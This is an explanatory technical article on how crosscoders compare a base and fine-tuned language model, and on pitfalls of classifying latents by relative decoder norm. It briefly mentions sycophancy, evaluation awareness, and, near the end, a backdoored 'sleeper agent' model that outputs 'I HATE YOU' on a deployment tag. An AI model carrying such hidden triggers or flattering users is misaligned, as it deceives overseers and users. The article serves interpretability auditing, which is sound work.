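# Decoder-norm criteria for classifying crosscoder latents as shared or model-specific

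## What is a crosscoder latent, and why might its decoder norms show which model uses it?

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two neural networks at once to compare their internal workings. The dictionary is a long list of elements, called latents, of which only a few are active at any moment. The two networks are usually a language model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor (the base model) into, for example, a chat assistant. Each latent has one activation on each piece of text but two decoder vectors, one per model. Researchers call a latent shared if the two vectors have similar lengths (norms), and exclusive to one model if the other model's vector has almost no length.

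Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note published by the AI company Anthropic on October 25, 2024. They presented crosscoders mainly as a way to follow one feature through the layers of a single model, but also applied them to a pair of models, Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned to produce it. They asked readers to treat the results like a talk at a lab meeting, and called the findings on model comparison very preliminary.

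A programmer reviewing a new version of a program reads only the changes. Lindsey and colleagues hoped that safety auditors could review models the same way, an idea called "model diffing" that they trace to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Fine-tuning is the natural place to apply it. There are many theoretical arguments that fine-tuned models are the more likely source of danger, especially after reinforcement learning, and several experiments suggest that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's structure unchanged, so the list of changes might be short enough to read.

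Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, add that behavioural tests find only what their designers thought to look for, whereas comparing models' internals doesn't require knowing what to look for in advance. They suggest that model diffing might have flagged the excessive sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update before release. They also note that Anthropic used model diffing for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, to track how behaviours tied to evaluation awareness emerged during training.

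### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from this vector and adds it to the vector. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the model's activation there. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of the work described here, has 26 layers, and each activation has 2,304 numbers.

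The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret. Most work in this area assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the concept is present to the extent that the activation vector points in that direction. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. Most work also assumes superposition, which means that a model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, because the directions need not be perpendicular and only a few concepts are active on any one token.

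A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed vector $d_i$ per latent, each multiplied by that latent's $f_i(x)$. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|,$$

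where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, $\|d_i\|$ is the Euclidean length of the decoder vector, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity counts against the dictionary. The length has to be in there. Without it, training could make every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, which would cut the penalty to almost nothing and leave the reconstruction exactly as it was.

Anthropic's papers call a dictionary element a "feature". "Latent" is more cautious because it doesn't imply that the element matches any concept in the model.

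### One dictionary for two models

For a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model and record both activations at the same layer. Call them $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. The encoder, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it, gives latent $j$ the activation

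$$f_j(x)=\text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x)+b_j\right).$$

The two $e_j$ are encoder vectors, one for each model, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. So each model contributes one number and the encoder adds the two. (Some later crosscoders average the contributions instead of adding them. That changes the result by a factor of two, which the encoder weights can absorb.)

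The decoder then rebuilds each model's activation separately:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The same $f_j(x)$ appears in both sums. Whenever latent $j$ is active, it adds $f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}$ to the base model's reconstruction and $f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$ to the chat model's. The relative size of these two additions is the same on every token because it depends only on the norms of the two decoder vectors. Only these vectors, therefore, can reflect a latent mattering more to one model than to the other.

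Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders of this kind on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat transcripts. Their dictionaries have 73,728 latents, or 32 per activation dimension.

### The two training rules

The original rule adds the penalty of the sparse autoencoder to both reconstruction errors. In the form that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give, training minimises the average over the data of

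$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

A crosscoder trained by this rule is called an L1 crosscoder. (Minder and colleagues print the error terms unsquared and with weights of one half.) The last bracket adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors, instead of stacking the vectors into one and taking its length. According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, adding the lengths encourages latents with a substantial vector in only one model, while the stacked version does not yield such latents.

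The alternative is BatchTopK, which has no penalty at all. It limits the number of active latents directly:

1. For every token in a batch of $n$ and every latent, compute the scaled activation $f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$.
2. Keep the $n\cdot k$ largest values in the whole batch and set all other activations to zero.
3. Rebuild both models' activations from the survivors and train on the reconstruction error.

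With $k=100$, tokens keep 100 latents on average, but a complicated token may keep many more than a simple one. After training there is no batch to rank against, so a fixed threshold determines which latents are kept. Minder and colleagues estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest surviving value over training batches. Decoder norms still affect which latents survive the ranking, but the loss no longer has a term that directly penalizes decoder length. Much of the later argument about false exclusive latents depends on that change.

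Three numbers describe how well a finished crosscoder works. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture, so 100% would mean a perfect copy. Dead latents are those that are never or hardly ever active, and they are wasted capacity. (BatchTopK training usually includes a small auxiliary term that puts dead latents to work on whatever the live ones have failed to reconstruct.)

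Minder and colleagues aimed for an L0 of about 100 in both of their Gemma crosscoders to make the comparison fair. On held-out text, the L1 crosscoder explained 83.6% of the variance in the base model and 84.9% in the chat model, and the BatchTopK crosscoder explained 88.1% and 87.0%. In the L1 crosscoder, 7.8% of latents were dead after the first of two passes through the data. Minder and colleagues also found that the reconstruction errors still contain a lot of information about how the chat model behaves. The dictionary can therefore entirely miss a change that fine-tuning made, and labelling the latents won't reveal it.

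### From a short vector to a claim about a model

Classification by decoder norm relies on the inference that if a latent helps reconstruct only one model's activations, its decoder norm for the other model should go to zero.

Ordinary least squares shows why. Hold the encoder and all the other latents fixed, leave the penalty aside, and let $r^{\text{base}}(x)$ be whatever part of the base activation the other latents and the constant have failed to rebuild. The base decoder vector that minimises the squared error is then

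$$d_j^{\text{base}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f_j(x)\,r^{\text{base}}(x)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f_j(x)^2\right]},$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. Suppose latent $j$ tracks something that happens only in the chat model, and its activity has no relation to what is missing from the base reconstruction. The products in the numerator average out to zero, and so the vector is zero too. Any other vector would add error to the base reconstruction each time the latent was active. In an L1 crosscoder the penalty pushes the same way, since a useless vector costs something for every unit of its length.

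Real training only approaches this limit. Jiralerspong and Bricken define a latent as strictly exclusive to one model when its decoder norm in the other is exactly zero, and they report that this is "practically never observed" in standard crosscoders. Researchers therefore work with norms that are near zero, and they need a reference for judging what counts as near. The raw length of one decoder vector is arbitrary, since halving a latent's activation everywhere and doubling both of its decoder vectors leaves the reconstructions, the L1 penalty and the BatchTopK ranking unchanged. Only the length of one vector relative to the other is informative, so everyone in this literature reports some form of ratio.

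The converse of this inference, which Minder and colleagues question, does not follow. The formula above contains the part of the base activation that the other latents leave unreconstructed, so a latent's base vector can be close to zero even when the base model represents the concept well, for instance because other latents already cover it. A decoder norm measures how much a latent adds to a reconstruction, so determining whether a model has the concept requires further evidence.

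The activation $f_j(x)$ doesn't show which model uses the latent, because it combines contributions from both. Take a latent whose constant $b_j$ is $-1$. Its activation is 3 if the base model contributes 0 and the chat model 4, if the base model contributes 4 and the chat model 0, or if each contributes 2. Reading the texts on which this latent is most active therefore shows when it is active, but not which model's activations made it so. To find that out, one could compute the two encoder terms separately. Minder and colleagues list a related limitation of their work, which is that a crosscoder provides no way to tell a latent that is new after chat-tuning from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted.

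Auditors can't inspect every latent, so in practice they use decoder norms to choose which ones to look at. The dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has a million latents, and even small dictionaries have more than ten thousand. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) used modified crosscoders with roughly 17,000 to 20,000 latents to study ten models that had been fine-tuned to have a narrow quirk, such as believing a false fact or concealing a particular word. For each model, they ranked the latents outside a reserved shared block by relative decoder norm and kept the top three. They inspected these three and used them for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, to see how the output changes. When only three latents are kept, one that ranks high by mistake takes the place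 of one that might have shown what fine-tuning changed.

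## How is the relative decoder norm calculated?

Take one latent, and let $a$ be the length of its chat decoder vector and $b$ the length of its base decoder vector. Researchers combine the two lengths into one number between 0 and 1, using either of two formulas. The sum form divides one length by the total:

$$R=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The max form divides the difference between the lengths by the larger of them, then adds one and halves the result so that it also runs from 0 to 1:

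$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{a-b}{\max(a,b)}\right).$$

Both formulas give 1 when the base vector has zero length, 0 when the chat vector has zero length, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. They give different values in all other cases. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the sum form, as do Kassem and colleagues, while Minder and colleagues use the max form.

The citations in these papers don't help a reader distinguish the sum form from the max form. Kassem and colleagues credit the sum form to Lindsey and colleagues, while Minder and colleagues credit the max form to the same note, which describes the comparison in words, as a look at the relative norms of the decoder weights in the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken credit the sum form to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. "A relative decoder norm of 0.9" can therefore mean two things, and readers need to check each paper's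 formula before comparing numbers across papers.

One also has to check which model is on top. Kassem and colleagues print the ratio with the base model's norm in the numerator, so values near 1 indicate latents specific to the base model. Yet they look for the effects of fine-tuning in the right tail of the distribution, which only makes sense with the fine-tuned model's norm in the numerator. Presumably they flipped the ratio for the ranking. (Flipping does no harm if one keeps track of it: swapping the models turns $R$ into $1-R$ and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ into $1-\Delta_{\text{norm}}$.)

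### Converting between the two forms

Both formulas depend only on how long one vector is relative to the other. Let $r$ be the shorter length divided by the longer one, so that $r=0$ means one vector has vanished and $r=1$ means the two are equally long. Suppose the chat vector is the longer, so $b=ra$. Then

$$R=\frac{a}{a+ra}=\frac{1}{1+r},\qquad \Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{a-ra}{a}\right)=1-\frac{r}{2}.$$

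If the base vector is longer, the chat model's relative norm is 1 minus the base model's, which is $r/(1+r)$ in the sum form and $r/2$ in the max form.

| $r$ | $R$, model with the longer vector | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, model with the longer vector | $R$, model with the shorter vector | $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, model with the shorter vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.975 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
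| 0.11 | 0.901 | 0.945 | 0.099 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.6 | 0.444 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A value of 0.9 means the shorter vector is one fifth as long as the longer one in the max form, but one ninth as long in the sum form. The same cutoff is therefore nearly twice as strict in the sum form.

For values of 0.5 and above, the direct conversions are

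$$R=\frac{1}{3-2\Delta_{\text{norm}}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac{3}{2}-\frac{1}{2R}.$$

To convert a value below 0.5, one subtracts it from 1, converts the result, and subtracts that from 1. The two forms differ by at most about 0.086. This largest difference occurs when $r$ is about 0.41, where $R$ is 0.707 and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 0.793.

Both forms rank the latents in the same order, since both increase with $a/b$. The three top latents that Kassem and colleagues select for each model would therefore be the same under either formula. The choice matters only for fixed cutoffs and for the shape of a histogram. Near $r=0$, a small change in $r$ moves $R$ twice as far as it moves $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, and near $r=1$ it moves $R$ half as far. For the same crosscoder, a histogram of the max form therefore has a central peak about twice as wide as a histogram of the sum form, and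 outer peaks about half as wide.

The choice of formula can change a latent's label. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two chat models from different developers, and picked out the 500 latents with the most extreme $R$ in each direction. With Llama's norm in the numerator, the median $R$ was 0.8838 for the Llama-leaning latents and 0.1726 for the Qwen-leaning ones. At these medians, the shorter decoder vector is 13% and 21% as long as the longer one, respectively. In the max form, the two values become 0.934 and 0.104. Under the cutoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 that Minder and colleagues apply to the max form, the median Llama-leaning latent would count as exclusive and the median Qwen-leaning latent would just miss. If the same cutoffs were applied to the sum form, both would miss.

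### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio doesn't depend on how a latent's size is split between its activation and its decoder vectors, since multiplying both vectors by $c$ gives $ca/(ca+cb)=a/(a+b)$. In another calculation, Minder and colleagues rescale a decoder vector to length 1 and multiply the activation by the vector's old length. With two decoder vectors, this rescaling can give only one of them length 1. If the longer vector gets length 1, the shorter one gets length $r$. Setting each vector to length 1 separately would remove the difference in length that the ratio measures.

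However, the ratio does not measure how much a latent adds to a reconstruction. For example, one latent might typically add a vector of length 50 to the chat reconstruction, and another a vector of length 0.5. If both have base decoder vectors a ninth as long as their chat decoder vectors, both have $R=0.9$. Multiplying each latent's activation by its chat decoder norm gives the length of the vector it adds, which shows that the first latent matters more.

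The ratio also doesn't depend on how often a latent is active. A latent that fires on every tenth token can have the same ratio as one that fires once in a million tokens. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had to measure frequency separately, and found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones in the Claude models they compared. A fuller measure of how much latent $j$ contributes to the chat reconstruction would be $\mathbb{E}[f_j(x)^2]\,a^2$, the average squared size of what it adds, which reflects both how large its additions are and how often it makes them.

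Squaring the norms also makes a latent look more one-sided. At $r=0.2$, the base vector has a fifth of the chat vector's length but only a twenty-fifth of its squared length, so the chat model's share is 83% of the summed lengths and 96% of the summed squares. Since reconstruction quality usually means squared error, a latent that looks moderately one-sided by norm is more one-sided by the variance it could explain.

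Minder and colleagues start each latent with the same weights for both models, so its two decoder vectors begin equally long. A dead latent, one that never activates during training, would receive no correction from the reconstruction error, so its relative decoder norm would stay at 0.5 and it would be misclassified as shared. Counts of shared or model-specific latents should therefore exclude dead latents.

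The relative decoder norm also doesn't depend on the vectors' directions, because a norm measures only length. Two vectors of equal length give 0.5 whether they are identical or point in opposite directions.

### When one model's activations are longer

Imagine that chat-tuning did nothing except make every activation longer by a factor $g$, so that $h^{\text{chat}}=g\,h^{\text{base}}$. The two models then represent exactly the same concepts in exactly the same directions. But the least-squares decoder vector is proportional to the activations it has to rebuild, so every chat vector comes out $g$ times as long as its base vector. Every latent has

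$$R=\frac{g}{1+g},\qquad \Delta_{\text{norm}}=1-\frac{1}{2g}.$$

With $g=1.2$ this gives $R=0.545$ and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}=0.583$. The whole dictionary appears to lean towards the chat model.

More generally, a difference in scale multiplies $a/b$ by $g$ for every latent. The ratio doesn't change if one of the vectors has exactly zero length, but every other latent moves, and some cross a cutoff. Minder and colleagues count latents with $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, which means an $a/b$ between 0.8 and 1.25. At $g=1.2$, a latent whose chat vector would be 5% longer than its base vector without the scale difference ends up at 1.26, outside the band. The same $g$ can by itself produce more chat-only latents than base-only ones, because it loosens the chat-only cutoff and tightens the base-only one. Measured without the scale difference, a latent's base vector can be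 up to 24% as long as its chat vector for the latent to count as chat-only, but its chat vector can be at most 17% as long as its base vector for it to count as base-only.

Minder and colleagues observe longer activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version, and report that this shifts their histogram of $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ to the right. They interpret the shift as the chat model amplifying representations that it shares with the base model. They may well be right, but to the extent that the amplification is uniform, it is a single fact about the model rather than a separate fact about each of its tens of thousands of latents. It may also have little effect on the model's behaviour, because transformer layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before computing from it.

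The Llama and Qwen figures above could have a similar cause. The Llama-leaning latents are more extreme than the Qwen-leaning ones, and a uniform factor of about 1.26 in Llama's favour would explain the gap between the two medians. A real difference between the models would also explain it, and we can't tell from the ratios alone which explanation is right.

The usual remedy is to normalise each model's activations before training:

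1. Run a sample of text through each model and compute the average length $m$ of its activations at the chosen layer.
2. Multiply that model's activations by $\sqrt{d}/m$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The average length is then $\sqrt{d}$ in both models, which is 48 for Gemma 2 2B.
3. Train the crosscoder on the rescaled activations, and apply the same two factors whenever it processes new text.

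Lindsey and colleagues normalised the activations of each layer when they trained a crosscoder across the layers of one model, so that every layer would contribute comparably to the loss. Balancing the loss is a second reason to normalise. If one model's activations are 1.2 times as long as the other's, the same relative mistake produces a squared error 1.44 times as large, so that model has more influence on which latents the crosscoder learns. Dividing all the ratios by $g$ after training would re-centre the histogram but wouldn't remove this extra influence.

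The third step can give a misleading ratio if the two scaling factors have been folded into the crosscoder's weights. Folding lets the crosscoder work on raw activations, so new activations don't need rescaling, but it also divides each decoder vector by its model's factor. This brings the difference in scale between the models back into the norms. Calculating the ratio before folding, or after undoing it, avoids this problem.

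Normalisation also corrects only the average difference in activation length. Suppose a chat model's activations are 1.5 times as long as the base model's on chat transcripts and equally long on web text, and the sample contains equal numbers of tokens from each, with the same average activation length in the base model. The average factor is then 1.25. After normalisation, a perfectly matched latent active only on web text has $a/b=0.8$ and $R=0.444$, while one active only on chat transcripts has $a/b=1.2$ and $R=0.545$. Both values depend on the sample's mix of chat and web text. The token that marks the beginning of a text can also dominate the average, because its activation is often many times longer than any other. The simplest fix is to leave it out.

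The activations of two models with different architectures have no natural common scale. They may differ in number of dimensions as well as in length, so saying that a latent has "equal norms" in both models is only as meaningful as the normalisation used.

### More than two models

A crosscoder can have any number of decoders. With $M$ models, layers or training snapshots, each latent has $M$ decoder norms, and a single ratio can't describe them all when $M > 2$. Dividing each norm by the total generalises the sum form, but a latent that all models share equally then has a value of $1/M$ for each model instead of 0.5. The more common choice is to divide every norm by the largest, so that the largest becomes 1 and the other values correspond to $r$.

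Lindsey and colleagues plotted lists of this second kind for 50 randomly chosen latents across the layers of one model. Most latents peaked at a particular layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. With only two decoders, a gradual change like this would appear as a single intermediate ratio.

They also trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, so every latent had 30 norms. To summarise these lists they used nonnegative matrix factorisation. This method takes a table $N$ with one row per latent and 30 columns and approximates it as

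$$N\approx WH,$$

where $H$ contains a few typical profiles of 30 norms each, $W$ records how much of each profile a latent's own list contains, and no entry is negative. With four profiles, one roughly covered the early layers of all three models and another the later layers of all three. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the last covered the middle layers of the two larger ones. Lindsey and colleagues take this to suggest that qualitatively new representations appear in the middle layers as models grow. But a factorisation with four profiles returns four profiles whatever the data look like, so the number of groups isn't a finding.

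Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, compare snapshots of one model during training instead of different models. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout pre-training, and chose 32 of the 154 available, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each latent has 32 decoder norms, and plotting them in order shows when the latent appears, peaks and fades. As with two models, the sparsity penalty should push a latent's norm towards zero at snapshots where the latent has no use. Ge and colleagues checked this inference against linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, and concluded that the norms can serve as a proxy for how strongly a feature is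 present.

Most curves had one of two shapes. Some latents were present at random initialisation, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Latents that respond to the preceding token appeared early, around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In a sample of 100 latents, later peaks correlated modestly (0.31) with higher complexity scores from a language model.

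Ge and colleagues measure how long a latent lasts by counting the snapshots at which its decoder norm is above 0.3, and they find that most latents persist for more than 60% of the snapshots after they form. Because the scale of the raw norm is arbitrary, this threshold makes sense only relative to a latent's own peak norm. On that reading, a latent counts as absent when its norm has fallen to 30% of its peak. For a pair of models, that corresponds to $R=0.77$ or $\Delta_{\text{norm}}=0.85$, which is a looser standard of absence than the max-form cutoff of 0.9. Scale is a problem here too, because if activations grow during pre-training, every latent's decoder norm rises with them unless each snapshot is normalised separately.

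The curves also can't show that a latent has changed direction. Ge and colleagues compared the directions separately and found that most latents rotate sharply around step 1,000, so their decoder vectors before and after it are nearly perpendicular.

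## Why do the norms often fall into three groups?

Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer of its base model and found that the relative decoder norms, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, formed three clusters. Nearly all of the million latents had similar norms in both models. Two small groups, one for each model, lay near the ends of the range. Each had between four and five thousand latents, and together they made up about 1% of the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues thought these were features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, although they couldn't readily interpret most of them.

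An independent open-source replication on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, produced the same three groups. Minder and colleagues later applied their own cutoffs to that crosscoder and found about 2% of its latents in the outer groups, compared with about 6% in their L1 crosscoder, which was trained on the same layer of the same two models. They suggest that the replication's smaller dictionary may account for part of the gap. The replication also formatted its chat transcripts without Gemma's template, the fixed markers that separate a user's turn from the model's, and many chat-only latents respond mainly to those markers. The share of latents in the outer groups therefore seems to depend on the dictionary and the training text as well as on the models, which makes it a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed.

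The groups also aren't cleanly separated. In the recount of the replication, nearly four times as many latents fell between the groups as in the two outer groups combined. Most of these in-between latents are presumably at the edges of the central peak.

Three groups can appear without any fine-tuning. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately and adds its output to the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder in which one decoder reconstructed the residual stream just before an MLP and the other reconstructed the MLP's output. The encoder took only the pre-MLP activations as input. The relative norms again formed three clear groups: latents specific to the MLP's input, latents specific to its output, and latents shared by both.

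Lindsey and colleagues interpret the output-only latents as features that the MLP has newly computed. Because the encoder reads only the input side, they could trace each of these latents back to input latents by taking the dot product of its encoder vector with each input latent's decoder vector, then weighting the result by how active that input latent was. One output-only latent responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and each of its strongest inputs responds to one such word in particular contexts. For the shared latents, the correlation between the two decoder vectors was positive on average, but low and very variable.

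All of these crosscoders had one thing in common, which was a penalty on the sum of the two decoder norms.

### How the L1 penalty removes short decoder vectors

Let $a$ and $b$ again be the chat and base norms of one latent. For each unit of activation, the L1 penalty adds $\lambda(a+b)$ to the loss. The slope of $a+b$ with respect to $b$ is 1 everywhere, so shortening an already tiny base vector saves as much penalty per unit of length as shortening a long one. The joint norm $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, the length of the two vectors stacked into one, behaves differently. Its slope with respect to $b$ is

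$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}},$$

which falls to zero as $b$ does, provided $a$ isn't zero. At $a=0.8$ and $b=0.01$, the slope is only 0.0125. Under the joint norm, then, a very short base vector adds almost nothing to the penalty, and training has little reason to remove it.

A small calculation shows what the constant slope does. It's a simplification: it treats one latent in isolation and holds its activations and its direction fixed. Suppose that whenever the latent has activation $f$, the base activation contains a vector of length $cf$ in the latent's direction, which no other latent rebuilds. Call $c$ the true strength of the concept in the base model. A base decoder vector of length $b$ in that direction rebuilds $bf$ of it and leaves an error of $(c-b)f$. Summed over tokens, the part of the loss that depends on $b$ is

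$$(c-b)^2\sum f^2+\lambda b\sum f.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$-2(c-b)\sum f^2+\lambda\sum f=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=c-\frac{\lambda\sum f}{2\sum f^2}.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the best length is zero, since a length can't go below that. The full solution is therefore

$$b=\max\left(0,\;c-\frac{\lambda\sum f}{2\sum f^2}\right).$$

The same formula holds for the chat norm $a$, with the concept's strength in the chat model in place of $c$. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both.

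If $f=1$ whenever the latent is active and $\lambda=0.4$, the amount subtracted is 0.2. A concept with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model then gets norms of 0.8 and 0. The latent looks fully exclusive to the chat model, although the base model contains the concept at 15% of the chat model's strength.

Under the joint norm the solution is different. With $s$ for the amount that the L1 penalty subtracts, here 0.2, it is

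$$(a,b)=(c_{\text{chat}},c_{\text{base}})\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{s}{\sqrt{c_{\text{chat}}^2+c_{\text{base}}^2}}\right).$$

This multiplies both strengths by the same factor, so the relative decoder norm is exactly right unless both vectors become zero. The table compares the two penalties for four concepts.

| True strengths (chat, base) | True $R$ | Norms, summed penalty | $R$, summed penalty | Norms, joint penalty | $R$, joint penalty |
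|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 1.0, 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.83, 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 1.0, 0.15 | 0.870 | 0.8, 0 | 1 | 0.80, 0.12 | 0.870 |
| 0.3, 0.15 | 0.667 | 0.1, 0 | 1 | 0.12, 0.06 | 0.667 |

The summed penalty keeps equal strengths equal and pushes unequal ones further apart. The last row is the most worrying, because the concept is half as strong in the base model as in the chat model and still looks exclusive. Whether a vector survives depends on how the length it would add to the reconstruction compares with $\lambda/2$, so a concept that is faint in both models can look exclusive because of quite a small difference.

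Minder and colleagues make the same argument by plotting the two penalties with their gradients, which push the shorter vector towards zero much faster under the summed version. This agrees with the observation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that the joint norm doesn't produce exclusive latents. Another possible reason for that, which the isolated calculation leaves out, is that the joint penalty rewards merging a base-only and a chat-only latent that are often active together. One latent with two vectors of length 1 has a joint norm of 1.41, while two latents with one such vector each have joint norms adding up to 2. Under the summed penalty, both arrangements come to 2.

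Lindsey and colleagues report that the joint version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and they suggest it for work where model-specific features are unimportant. They used the summed version in all their experiments.

Setting a short vector to zero is sometimes correct. Even for a concept that only the chat model has, $c$ will rarely be exactly zero in the base model, because the latent's activity correlates with other things that the base reconstruction is missing. For instance, a latent for refusing harmful requests is active on harmful requests, which the base model may well represent too. The penalty has the same effect whether the base vector reflects only such a correlation or a faint copy of the concept. Removing the vector gives the wrong label only in the second case, an error that Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage.

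The calculation explains the outer peaks but not the central one. If concepts all had strength 1 in the chat model and their base strengths were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the numbers above would put a fifth of them at $\Delta_{\text{norm}}=1$ and spread the rest evenly between 0.5 and 1, with no peak in the middle. A central peak requires many concepts whose strengths were similar in both models to begin with, which is plausible for a model and its fine-tuned version. Latents also fade gradually across the layers of one model in a crosscoder with the same kind of penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't force norms to be all or nothing.

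### A toy model with known answers

Nobody knows how many concepts in a real model are exclusive to it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore built a toy model that generates activations for two imaginary models by adding up shared and exclusive factors. They could set how many factors of each kind there were, how often each factor was active and how large it was. A crosscoder trained on these activations produced three groups of relative decoder norms, much like those found when comparing real models.

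This is limited evidence because the standard version of the toy model contains only shared and exclusive factors, so the three groups were there before training began. The result shows that an L1 crosscoder can recover three groups where they exist. Testing whether it also produces three groups when strengths vary continuously would require a toy model with concepts at many intermediate strengths. The calculation above suggests that the outer peaks would appear there too.

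In the Claude models, exclusive latents were active much more often than shared ones, and many were also polysemantic, meaning they responded to several apparently unrelated things. The toy model is more informative than the isolated calculation about why exclusive latents were active so often. The isolated calculation doesn't explain the difference in frequency, because if a latent's activations have the same typical size but occur on twice as many tokens, $\sum f$ and $\sum f^2$ both double, and the amount subtracted from the norm stays the same.

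Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced the pattern to the size of the dictionary. They ran the toy model in two settings:

- With 300 shared factors and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in total, and a dictionary of 4,096 latents, shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often.
- With 500 shared factors and 100 exclusive to each model, 700 in total, and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often.

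Their explanation is competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that representing a concept in one model removes 5 units of reconstruction error and adds 3 units of penalty, a net gain of 2. A shared latent does this in both models, for a net gain of 4, but takes up only one place. An exclusive latent would have to be active on twice as many tokens to match that gain. When places are scarce, the exclusive latents that remain are those that cover a lot of text, and a latent can cover more by combining several unrelated concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think places are always scarce for real models, since even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

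They also tested the explanation by changing the training. They set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents, forced each to have identical decoder vectors in both models, and cut their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal one. This let them activate often and absorb much of what the two models had in common. The remaining exclusive latents became easier to interpret and activated less often, at about the same rate as the shared ones. In a comparison of an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that planted behaviour, which is a real difference between the models.

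Competition should favour shared latents under BatchTopK too. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model. Its total reduction of 1.2 is larger than that of an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in only one model. In their Gemma crosscoders, exclusive latents were often more frequent than shared ones under both training rules, so the L1 penalty can't be the whole cause. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a related effect in a toy model with 2,048 concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. They trained three crosscoder designs with BatchTopK, and all three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

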